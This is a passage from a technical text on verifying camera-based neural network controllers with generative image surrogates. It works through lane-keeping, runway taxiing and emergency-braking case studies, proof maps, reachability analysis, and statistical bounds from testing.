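To measure how well the surrogate imitates AirSim, Serrano and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and obtained 0.823. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed this index to predict how similar two images look to a person. It compares a small window of image A with the same window of image B:

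SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of the window, and σ is the standard deviation of its pixels, which measures contrast. The covariance σ_AB measures how much the pixels of A and B rise and fall together. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and opposite patterns can score almost −1. The score of an image is the average over its windows.

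Wang and colleagues illustrated the index by distorting a photograph of a boat in several ways, all with the same mean squared error. Shifting the brightness of the whole picture gave a score of 0.99, stretching the contrast 0.92, adding random specks 0.77 and blurring 0.71.

A score of 0.823 is hard to interpret for lane images. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index is very sensitive to differences near black. A black window and one with a brightness of 2/255 look the same to a person, but the formula gives them a score of about 0.62. The surrogate's last step is a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0, so it can't produce pure black. If it draws a black area with a brightness of 0.01, the score there is only 0.5. The overall score could therefore mean that the surrogate puts the lines in slightly wrong places, which would matter for estimating distance. It could also mean only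 that the black areas are 1% grey, which probably wouldn't matter. The score is also an average over many images, which can hide a few bad ones.

The sigmoid also prevents the surrogate from producing a completely black or white pixel, so strictly speaking, the proof covers none of the black-and-white images used to train the surrogate.

### The dReal solver and the proof map

For the first experiment, Serrano and colleagues considered distances from −3 to −0.37 metres and yaw angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, though the paper gives slightly wider ranges elsewhere. They divided this rectangle into a 20 × 20 grid of cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6°, and required that |p(ĝ(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 throughout each cell.

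The two networks contain sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents, smooth curves that a mixed-integer program can't represent exactly, so Serrano and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver for formulas with non-linear functions. Given a formula for an error of at least 0.25 metres, dReal discards every part of a cell where interval bounds rule out such an error and splits the rest. It stops when nothing is left ("unsat") or the remaining boxes reach a chosen precision δ.

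Suppose the error on one very small remaining box lies between 0.2496 and 0.2504. The solver can't determine whether the error reaches 0.25, so with δ = 0.001 it stops and returns "δ-sat".

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, worked out what these answers guarantee. "Unsat" means that the formula has no solution, while "δ-sat" means only that it has one if its equations may be off by up to δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains a sine, but allowing this error makes an algorithm possible whenever the variables have bounded ranges. Anyone can check a suspected counterexample by running the two networks on it.

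Serrano and colleagues call the collected verdicts a proof map, which assigns −1 to a cell with a proof, 1 to a cell with a counterexample, and 0 to an undecided cell. To save time, they first tested the centre of each cell, since a counterexample there settles the cell without running dReal. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| | Intact line | Broken line |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
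| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved | 218 | 89 |
| Counterexample found | 56 | 88 |
| Undecided | 126 | 65 |

The first map took 208 hours, or about half an hour per cell, with up to five cells running at once. Tiler took just over two seconds of processor time per cell for a network with about 25 times as many weights as these two networks combined. But its cells were much smaller, and its solver was made for ReLUs.

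Counterexamples appeared where the car was close to the line at negative yaw angles, and where it was nearly 3 metres away at positive ones. A developer can render a counterexample's configuration in AirSim to see whether p also fails on the simulator's image or only on the surrogate's. Serrano and colleagues suggest generating more training images around such failures.

### A latent for the broken line

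The second experiment adds a variation that the configuration doesn't describe. Serrano and colleagues masked about half of the training images with a diagonal band, which left a gap of varying width in the line. They had a conditional variational autoencoder learn this variation rather than making the width a third parameter. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent, here a single number z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from d, θ and z. Since d and θ already determine where the line is, z is useful mainly for describing the gap. After training, the decoder serves as the surrogate ĝ(d, θ, z).

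The latent z doesn't automatically leave the line's position unchanged. If z moved the line, ĝ(d, θ, z) would show it at some distance other than d, and the verifier would compare the network's estimate with the wrong answer. Serrano and colleagues found they had to keep the encoder very small, with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, to stop the viewpoint from changing with z.

They also needed a new perception network because the first one failed on broken lines. The proof map covers z from −0.1 to 0.1, in two halves of 11 × 11 cells each.

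The results look poor for such a weak property. The printed distances run from −1 to −0.75 metres, a range of 25 centimetres, while the tolerance is 50 centimetres. A network that always output −0.875 metres would be wrong by at most 12.5 centimetres and would pass in all 242 cells, but the trained network fails in at least 88 of them. Either the trained network is very inaccurate here, or the printed range and the tolerance are in different units.

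It is also unclear how wide a gap the proved cells allow, because Serrano and colleagues don't translate the latent range of −0.1 to 0.1 into widths. Training usually pushes the latent of such a model towards a standard normal distribution, and only about 8% of that distribution lies in this range.

### A generator for runway images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied the idea to an aircraft that steers by its camera. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, while Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The aircraft, a small Cessna, taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a network estimates the distance y from the centreline and the heading error θ. The steering angle follows from the two estimates:

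φ = −0.74y − 0.44θ

With y in metres and the angles in degrees, an aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and parallel to it steers back towards it at 3.7°.

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all along one 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduced them to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. The images cover y up to 11 metres and θ up to 30° in either direction. Two images with the same y and θ can still differ, because the centreline is dashed and the camera may be beside a dash or a gap. The generator has two latents to represent such differences.

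They trained the image generator as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), alongside a second network called the discriminator. The generator turns a configuration and random latents into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image with that configuration came from the training set. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish generated images from training images, and adjusts the generator to produce images that are harder to distinguish.

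The resulting generator used convolutions, which most verifiers at the time didn't support. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to reproduce its images. The simpler network has 232,000 weights, compared with the original's 2.76 million. *Stochastic World Models* later compared images from both networks with about 1,000 X-Plane images and found almost the same structural similarity (SSIM), 0.849 for the simpler network and 0.855 for the original.

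### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

The lane experiment treated each image separately. In a closed loop, the steering command changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next image, so small errors can add up. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, and that it ends up near the centre. Both properties concern the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft can get into.

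The aircraft moves according to two equations, applied every Δt = 0.05 seconds:

y ← y + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. The steering angle changes only once a second. The computation has five steps:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, each 17 centimetres by 0.47°.
2. For each cell, use a verifier on the joined network to find the lowest and highest steering angle for any state in the cell and any values of the latents.
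3. Put the extreme values into the equations of motion to get a box that contains every possible state one second later.
4. Mark every cell that the box touches.
5. Repeat from the marked cells.

For example, if the aircraft starts in the cell with y from 4.98 to 5.16 metres and θ from 0° to 0.47°, and the verifier finds steering angles between −4.6° and −3.0°, then after one second θ lies between −4.6° and −2.5°, and y between 4.79 and 5.07 metres. This box touches 3 cells in one direction and 5 in the other, so the aircraft may be in any of 15 cells.

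The verifier runs in step 2, once per cell. Both properties can then be checked on a graph with arrows from each cell to its possible successors. To find the safe starting states, one marks the cells beyond the runway edges, then repeatedly marks every cell with an arrow into a marked cell until there are no more to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway however long it taxis. To show that it approaches the centre, one follows the arrows forward from the starting cells. If a step leaves the set of possible cells unchanged, all later steps will too.

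### What the taxiing proof covers

The aircraft stays on the runway from any position between the edges, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing away from the centre. In many of them it probably leaves the runway. For example, an aircraft 9.5 metres from the centreline and heading 30° outwards moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second and crosses the edge in 0.2 seconds. The method can't confirm such failures, because an arrow in the graph shows only that a move may be possible.

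If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the reachable set shrinks to a small region around the centre and stops changing after 16 seconds. An aircraft that starts at the edge and points slightly outwards would still leave the runway briefly before turning back, so this convergence doesn't imply that the aircraft stays on the runway throughout.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the analysis and obtained a final set of 661 cells after 22 seconds. They identified two reasons why this set is larger than necessary. First, the box in step 3 combines extremes that don't occur together. For example, it pairs the greatest distance from the centreline with the weakest correction, although the aircraft steers back harder when it is farther away. Second, step 4 treats a whole cell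 as reachable even if the box only touches its corner. Cai and colleagues reduced the final set to 240 cells by tracking how steering depends on position and analysing two seconds at a time.

The proof of "forever" also assumes that the rest of the runway looks like the 200 metres shown in the training images. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft covers that distance in 40 seconds.

### Steering more than once a second

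One steering command per second is slow for a real vehicle. More frequent commands usually improve control, but they make this proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect on the taxiing system with a modified version of the method:

| Commands per second | Cells reported safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
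| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |
| Continuous control, wider margin | 83% |

The cause is the rounding up to whole cells. At 100 commands per second, an aircraft that points 5° outwards moves about 4 millimetres sideways between commands. Because the aircraft could be within 4 millimetres of its cell's border, the analysis also marks the next cell. It then assumes that the aircraft could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far side, and marks another cell 0.01 seconds later. In one second the marked region can spread by 100 cells, or 17 metres, while the real aircraft moves less than half a metre sideways.

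To analyse continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the joined network near each cell with a linear formula for the steering angle, plus or minus a margin. They fit the formula to simulated samples and set the margin to the largest deviation. CORA, a tool that computes reachable sets for differential equations, can then compute where the aircraft could go over time without stopping at each command. They check that the aircraft stays within the region where they fitted the formula, and enlarge the region if it doesn't. The method still divides the states into cells, but the number of roundings no longer depends on how often the network issues a command.

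The 84% isn't yet proven, because the margin comes from samples and a verifier still has to confirm that the network never exceeds it. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but these could neither confirm nor refute the margin for about 80% of the cells, even with time limits of up to 12 hours. Most of the other cells passed, but in a few the network exceeded the margin by around 5%. Widening every margin by 10% lowered the safe share only to 83%, but a second round of checks had similar results.

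One likely reason is that verifiers normally compare a network's output with fixed numbers, while here the limits change with the input. To run the verifiers on this question, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had to add connections that carry the input to the network's output, or write special code.

### What a range of latents does and does not cover

The taxiing proof covers the full range of both latents in every cell, but the range itself is somewhat arbitrary. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latents between −1 and 1. After their first verification results showed that it often produced images with visible defects near the ends of this range, they reduced it to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the square of possible latent values. Excluding images that don't resemble a runway makes sense, but latent values have no physical meaning, so one can't tell from them whether the smaller range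 also excludes realistic views.

To check, Katz and colleagues measured what they call recall. For each training image, they used an optimiser to search for the closest image that the generator can produce at the same position and heading. A distance of 1 equals turning one pixel from black to white. Reducing the range did not significantly change these distances, and even the worst match for the generator they used differed only slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. The results support the choice of range, but only for views like those in the training set.

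Another generator in the same study shows why such a check is necessary. Katz and colleagues also trained the small network directly as a GAN, without copying the larger one. It suffered from mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of images, and seemed to produce only views between the dashes. A proof with this generator could have covered every latent value from −1 to 1 without including any clear view of a dash.

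A range of latents can also allow image sequences that can't happen. The analysis lets the latents take any values in the range at each new command, so dashes can appear and disappear in any order. On a real runway, the aircraft's speed determines when the next dash comes into view. A controller that is safe for every order is safe for the real one, but the impossible orders may leave some cells undecided.

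Geng and colleagues think latents harm verification because developers have to set wide bounds on numbers they can't interpret. On four control tasks, they compared a conditional GAN with a generator that receives only the state. The reachable sets computed with the GAN were 2 to 637 times larger in area, and its images were less accurate. The difference was largest in pole balancing, where the state fully determines the image and a latent can only add errors. On the runway, a generator without latents would draw one image for each position and heading, perhaps with a faint, averaged dash, and the proof wouldn't cover the other views from there.

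X-Plane provides the aircraft's distance along the runway, so a developer could use that as a third parameter instead. The proof would then cover a stated length of runway, with the dashes in their real order. The proof would need more cells, and it would still omit differences that neither the three parameters nor a latent describes, such as skid marks or wet tarmac.

None of this closes the remaining gap between the generator's images and the simulator's. One way to narrow it, which Katz and colleagues left for future work, is to combine the latents with pixel noise. For a bound on the steering angle, the requirement would be

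∀ s, ∀ z, ∀ x with ‖x − ĝ(s, z)‖ ≤ r: φ_min ≤ φ(x) ≤ φ_max

where φ(x) is the steering angle for image x. The bound would then hold for every simulator image within distance r of a generated one at the same state, and the recall measurements could help in choosing r. But the verifier would have to consider 128 noisy pixels as well as the four original inputs, which brings back much of the difficulty that the generator was meant to remove.

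## Emergency braking from camera images: from partial to complete verification

The taxiing proof used images of 128 pixels and one steering command a second. Cai and colleagues also tried their improved method on a harder system, a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, with images of 32 × 32 pixels and a new command every 0.05 seconds. They could prove or refute safety for about 61% of the starting situations. Later work addressed the other 39%, so we can use this system to see how far verification has come since and what that progress required.

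### The car and its 10,000 cells

A starting state consists of the distance d to the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. The images come from the driving simulator CARLA. A convolutional network estimates d from the image, and a small second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u, from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). The second network learned to brake by trial and error in simulation. At each step the state changes as follows:

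d ← d − 0.05v

v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car must stop before the distance d reaches zero. A grid divides the starting states into 100 × 100 cells, each spanning 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. A cell counts as proved if the car stops in time from every starting state in it, and as falsified if someone finds a starting state in it from which the car crashes. For verification, a GAN with four latent variables replaces the camera and generates a greyscale image for each distance.

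(Cai and colleagues print 0.0042 and 0.009 instead of 2.53 and 5.40. The two versions agree if speed is a fraction of 30 m/s and time counts in steps. As metres per second squared, the printed figures would give a car at 30 m/s a stopping time of at least 38 minutes.)

These equations determine the outcome in most of the cells, whatever the network does. Under full braking, the car slows by 7.93 m/s every second and needs about v²/15.86 + 0.025v metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, or 57.5 metres from top speed. About 3,300 cells contain a start from which no controller could stop the car in time. Without any braking, the car still slows by 2.53 m/s every second, far more than a real car does when the driver lifts off the accelerator. It then stops within v²/5.06 + 0.025v metres, which is 20 metres from a speed of 10 m/s. In 3,776 cells, that leaves enough room even from the nearest and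 fastest start. The camera images can affect the outcome only in the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

### Several steps as one network

The taxiing proof's bounds are loose because it combines extremes and rounds up to whole cells. Cai and colleagues use composition and unrolling to address these two problems. Composition joins the image generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one function F, which takes a state s and latents z and returns the next state. A verifier that bounds F directly can account for how the command depends on the state.

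Unrolling makes the rounding less frequent. The output of F goes straight into another copy of F, and the rounding happens only at the end:

s₃ = F(F(F(s, z₁), z₂), z₃)

Each copy has its own latents, so three steps of the braking system give a function of 14 inputs (distance, speed and three sets of four latents). The function also contains three copies of every network layer, which limits how many steps a verifier can handle.

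Composition was unexpectedly difficult for taxiing because the equations of motion contain the tangent of the steering angle, and α,β-CROWN's first rough bounds on that angle were so wide that the tangent became infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, a verifier that records how the outputs of a ReLU network depend on its inputs, and approximated the motion with a linear formula plus an error margin. The table shows how much this helped.

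| | Earlier method | Composition, 1 step | Composition, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after 2 seconds | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set | 661 | 383 | 240 |

The two-step version took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step version. The extra computing is worthwhile when the problem gets harder. With cells twice as long and twice as wide, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

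### Why 0.05 seconds is too short

The braking equations are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them to the network as an extra layer and verify the result with α,β-CROWN. The one-step version didn't prove any cell safe, not even one with a car almost 60 metres away moving at less than 0.3 m/s.

The cause is the same rounding that created the problem with frequent steering commands on the runway. A car at 0.3 m/s that hardly brakes loses about 0.13 m/s in one step, so its speed is still in the lowest row of cells. It has also moved 1.5 centimetres and may have entered the next cell towards the obstacle. The method must then assume the car could be anywhere in that cell, at any speed up to 0.3 m/s. After a hundred such steps, the method can no longer rule out that the car hits the obstacle.

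To rule that out, the car must lose at least 0.3 m/s, the height of a cell, between one rounding and the next. That takes a deceleration of 6 m/s² if the method rounds after every step, 3 m/s² if it rounds after two, and 2 m/s² if it rounds after three. The car's deceleration without braking, 2.53 m/s², is enough only in the last case. The number of proved cells rose accordingly, from 0 with one step to 384 with two and 2,669 with three. Simulations falsified 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling a fourth step would have made the network too large to analyse in a reasonable time.

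Cai and colleagues then tried controllers that issue fewer commands per second. The table sorts their results by the time between roundings.

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Unrolled steps | Cells proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.1 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.2 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.3 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
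| 0.4 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.6 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

(These figures follow the main text of the paper. A table in its appendix has the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second the wrong way round.)

Rows with the same time between roundings have almost the same number of proofs, regardless of how many commands the controller issues in that time. Slower control is slightly less safe, with 3,521 falsified cells at 10 commands per second and 3,617 at 5, but it leaves far fewer cells undecided, 740 and 348 respectively. An engineer who wanted a proof could therefore be tempted to choose the slower controller, although it crashes from more starting states.

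### Generators without latents

Geng and colleagues call their latent-free generator, a small network, a deterministic world model. "World model" is a common name for a network that predicts what an agent will observe. Ordinary training on pixel errors tends to neglect the thin pole or distant car that the controller depends on, because most of the image is background. They therefore give more weight to the pixels that matter, and add a penalty when the controller reacts differently to the generated image and the camera image. On their four tasks, the controller's error on generated images was 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than with a GAN.

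They also measured the sources of the remaining looseness. For each of several small sets of starting states, they compared the verifier's bounds with thousands of simulated runs, then repeated the calculation with a nearly exact range for the controller's actions. On average, bounding the generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, and bounding the equations of motion caused the rest. The generator and controller's share was 36% to 62% for very small starting sets and 83% to 96% for sets ten times as wide.

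This is why they use action-guided splitting, which uses a few simulated runs to choose which parameter to split. In pole balancing, a single image doesn't show how fast the cart is moving, so a rule based only on the current action never splits the speed. That rule left 86% of the starting states undecided. But the speed determines where the cart will be in later images, and action-guided splitting accounts for this by comparing the actions over the whole run. A statistical model fitted to simulations decides which cells to examine first.

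| Task | Parameters | Undecided, splitting every parameter | Undecided, action-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 2 | 20.4% | 4.3% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 21.9% | 8.2% |
| Emergency braking | 4 | 80.6% | 55.6% |

This braking task uses 96 × 96 pixel images and 10 commands per second. The car starts only 6 to 8 metres from the obstacle at 6.0 to 6.4 m/s and must stop without a collision but no more than 3.5 metres away, so braking too hard is also a failure. Each run had 400 seconds of computing time for two parameters and 800 for four. The two extra parameters are the strength of the brakes and the deceleration without braking, which vary to represent worn brakes and slippery roads. The algorithm used 53% of its splits on them, although neither is visible in the image. The separate 10,000-cell task keeps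 both constant, so its proofs cover only one set of brakes on one road surface.

### Closing the undecided cells

In 2026, a group at Stanford University returned to the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Its first attempt, *Closing the Loop*, settled 1,116 of them. Of these, 1,105 followed from the stopping distance without braking, a calculation that takes microseconds and involves no network. Analyzing the networks took 120 GPU-hours and settled only the other 11.

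The 1,105 cells also change the meaning of the earlier proofs. About 3,776 cells are safe without braking, and none of them can be among the falsified ones. If 1,105 of them were undecided, Cai and colleagues must have already proved the other 2,670 or so, which accounts for practically all of their 2,669 proofs. Their method therefore established almost nothing about the perception network at 20 commands per second, since the car would have been safe from those cells whatever the network's output. This doesn't apply to their slower controllers. At 10 commands per second, the car has to brake in nearly 2,000 of the 5,739 proved cells.

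The second attempt, the group's work on stochastic world models, decided all the remaining cells. It uses an idea from *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which combines forward and backward analysis for controllers that receive the vehicle's state directly. Forward analysis computes which states the system can reach, and its bounds usually become looser with every step. Backward analysis computes which states could lead to a crash. Forward analysis can cover, for example, the first 15 of 20 steps and backward analysis the last 5, so neither has to cover the whole period. The system is safe if no forward set contains a crash and the last forward set shares no state with the backward sets.

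The backward sets must contain every state that could lead to a crash, so they may be too large but never too small. If the system must instead reach a goal, the backward sets may contain only states that are certain to reach it. Backward steps usually take more computation, because the verifier has to find a network's inputs from its outputs. Akinwande and colleagues therefore made at most a quarter of the steps backward.

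For the car, the backward part can be simple. Suppose forward analysis shows that after one second the car is at least 12 metres from the obstacle and travelling at no more than 7 m/s. From that speed it stops within 9.9 metres even without braking, so it can't crash. The verifier doesn't need to bound the networks for the 56 further steps that such a stop could take.

The full procedure has five parts:

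1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random starts in each cell, then searches more closely where a crash seems likely.
2. Forward analysis bounds the distance and speed one step at a time. A cell passes if the upper bound on the speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive.
3. If a cell fails, the procedure adjusts the linear bounds to make them tighter and splits the cell into 4, 16 or 36 parts, all of which must pass.
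4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one function, as in unrolling, so that the bounds still depend on the starting state.
5. Backward analysis checks whether a crash is still possible from the last state that forward analysis could bound.

The procedure follows the car for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Even a car that starts at 30 m/s and never brakes has stopped by then, so no crash can happen after the period the proofs cover.

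| Result | Greyscale images from the GAN | Colour images from a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved by tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Proved in total | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

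On the greyscale images, backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, including all 2,669 proved earlier. That is almost exactly the number of cells that are safe without braking. The main advance is in the other 2,762 cells, where the car is safe only because the network detects the obstacle and brakes in time. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided.

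The colour result is less complete than "over 80% resolved" suggests. If the 4,677 proved cells include all those that are safe without braking, only about 900 of the proofs depend on the network. Most of the 1,825 undecided cells would then also depend on the network, which makes them harder to decide. The procedure hasn't yet analysed 1,822 of them, so there is no evidence that they are unusually difficult or dangerous. On the greyscale images, the last 20% of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. Based on this, the group estimates that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

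The group computed the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and compared them with 64-bit results to look for discrepancies. It doesn't claim that the bounds are sound against rounding errors inside the software library it used.

### Resolved, falsified and safe

In a complete result, every cell has a verdict. On the greyscale images, more than a third of the verdicts are "falsified", but about 3,300 of the 3,464 falsified cells contain starts from which full braking would also fail. In the other 150 or so, the controller brakes too late or too gently, although a better one could have stopped in time. An engineer would want to look at those cells first. The published totals don't separate the two groups, but the stopping distance is enough to tell them apart.

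A single failing start falsifies a cell, even if the rest of the cell is safe. In the cell covering distances of 14.4 to 15.0 metres and speeds of 15.0 to 15.3 m/s, full braking from the farthest and slowest start stops the car with about 40 centimetres to spare, but from the nearest and fastest start the car would need about 70 centimetres more than it has. Smaller cells would locate the border between safe and unsafe starts more precisely but couldn't remove it.

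As in the road experiment, shares of the grid aren't probabilities, because a car 3 metres from an obstacle at 108 km/h counts as much as one 50 metres away at city speed.

The greyscale and colour columns describe different systems, with different images, perception networks and generators, so a cell can be proved in one column and falsified in the other without contradiction. The 34 additional falsified cells in the colour column could be due to the generated images or to the perception network.

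### Latents with a physical meaning

During training, each of the greyscale GAN's four latents was drawn from a standard normal distribution, but all the proofs restrict them to the range from −0.01 to 0.01. About 0.8% of a standard normal distribution lies in that range, and all four latents fall into it together about four times in a billion. The proofs therefore cover hardly more than one image for each distance. Within that range, the GAN is close to the latent-free generators of Geng and colleagues, although it was trained to generate many more images.

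The Stanford group's stochastic world model keeps the variation but ties it to a physical quantity. In the colour model, the latent is the sun's height above the horizon, from 0° to 90°. The group trained this model on 13,056 images from 240 drives in CARLA, each with the sun at a different height. A developer can interpret a range of the latent as a range of times of day and check it against the conditions in which the car will drive. Like the dashes on the runway, the sun can change in impossible ways, because the group's formal definition of the system lets it jump across the sky 20 times a second.

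The model is a linear layer followed by a few small convolutions, all of which standard verifiers can bound. It has only 28,591 weights and trains in about 30 seconds. The table compares the braking generators on 2,487 CARLA images that were not used to train the world models. The typical pixel error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Weights | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
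|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Greyscale world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison favours the world models in two ways. The test images come from the same set of recordings as the world models' training images, whereas the GANs' training data is unpublished and may show other streets or weather. The colour world model also received the correct height of the sun for each image, while the GANs generated every image with their latents at the middle of the range. The world models' advantage was smaller on the runway images, where both kinds of generator learned from the same data. A world model with 231,000 weights reached a similarity of 0.904 there, compared with 0.849 for a GAN of the same size.

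Even so, the greyscale GAN reproduces the general brightness of the scene but little of its structure. The only complete verification result is therefore for the generator with the lowest similarity in the table. The group has not proved any relation between either generator's images and camera images.

### The price of attention layers

The colour version of the benchmark originally came with a perception network that contains an attention layer. This layer combines information from all parts of the image, using weights computed from the image. A verifier must therefore bound products of uncertain quantities, which is much harder than bounding a convolution, where the weights are fixed.

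Cai and colleagues did verify this version at 10 commands per second. Within three unrolled steps they proved 5,707 cells and falsified 3,517, which took 3,609 hours compared with 374 for the greyscale version. They reported no result for 20 commands per second. When the Stanford group tried that case with the original colour GAN, the problem didn't fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, a data-centre processor. The colour results above therefore use the group's own generator and a convolutional perception network.

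To measure how attention affects verification, the group used 10 GPU-hours to try to verify each of three perception networks on the same part of the grid, with distances from 10.8 to 16.8 metres and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. The car has to brake to avoid a crash in all these cells.

| Perception network | Weights | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
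| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

(The convolutional network finished the 100 cells early and went on to others.)

The largest network is more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one but has only a twelfth as many proofs. Attention accounts for part of this drop, since the small attention network has about half as many proofs as the convolutional one at nearly the same size and accuracy. The larger size reduces the number by another factor of 5.5. The better accuracy seems to come from the size, since attention alone reduced the error by only a millimetre. A larger convolutional network might therefore be a better compromise, but the group didn't test one.

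Choosing between the networks is difficult for a developer. An average error of 38 centimetres matters little at 50 metres but could determine whether a car stops just short of an obstacle or hits it. The more accurate network probably brakes better, but proving this would take months on a single GPU, at about one GPU-hour per cell.

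## What testing on samples can and cannot establish

Proving that the most accurate braking network is safe would take months, but a graphics processor can run it on a million images in minutes. Most developers rely on such tests. Girard-Satabin and colleagues object that testing can at best put statistical bounds on failures. They point to a crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that few test designers would have thought of. A statistical bound can still be useful, especially for systems that no verifier can handle.

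### The bound after a clean run of tests

Suppose a network fails on a share q of all images. A randomly drawn image passes with probability 1 − q, and n independently drawn images all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a run without failures would be a surprising coincidence. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for q gives the limit

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a network passes all n tests on independently drawn samples, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The 95% describes the method rather than the network. If the true failure rate were at or above the limit, at most one test run in 20 would finish without a failure.

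If the network were right on 500 of the 7 × 7 obstacle images, drawn at random from the 19,650 with at most three obstacles, its failure rate would be below 0.6%, but it could still be wrong on about 117 images. The proof rules out any missed obstacle in the danger zone. If the 500 images were instead drawn from all 2⁴⁹ black-and-white images, the bound would still be 0.6%, but the network could be wrong on more than 3 trillion images.

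If a network passes n independent random tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many tests for the same limit, while lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

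### What the bound assumes

The tests must be independent. A camera that records 30 images a second collects three million in 28 hours of driving, but consecutive images are nearly identical. If the scene changes substantially only every ten seconds, the drive provides about 10,000 independent tests, and the limit is about 3 in 10,000 rather than one in a million. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports the same requirement for the scenario approach, a family of methods that derive guarantees for controllers from random samples.

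The test images must also come from the distribution that the system will encounter. If 1% of the test images show fog, an overall failure rate of 0.6% could mean that the system fails on 60% of the foggy images. On a coast where 30% of images are foggy, it could then fail on 18% of all images. A proof that covers foggy images would hold however common fog is.

Finally, nobody may use the test set to choose or improve the network. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks whose failure rates are exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, if the test runs are independent. To allow for 20 candidates, the developer divides the 5% by 20, which raises the limit to about 6/n. A developer who retrains a network on the failures found in a test needs new images for the next test.

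### What testing can do that a proof can't

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of parameters in S. Three million tests without a failure give the same limit whether S has two parameters or two hundred, whereas adding two parameters to the road scene would have lengthened Tiler's computation from 15 hours to about 1,700 years. Producing the three million images would take about three hours at the speed at which Santa Cruz and colleagues rendered their road sign. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that existing verifiers for one kind of global robustness can handle networks of at most tens of neurons.

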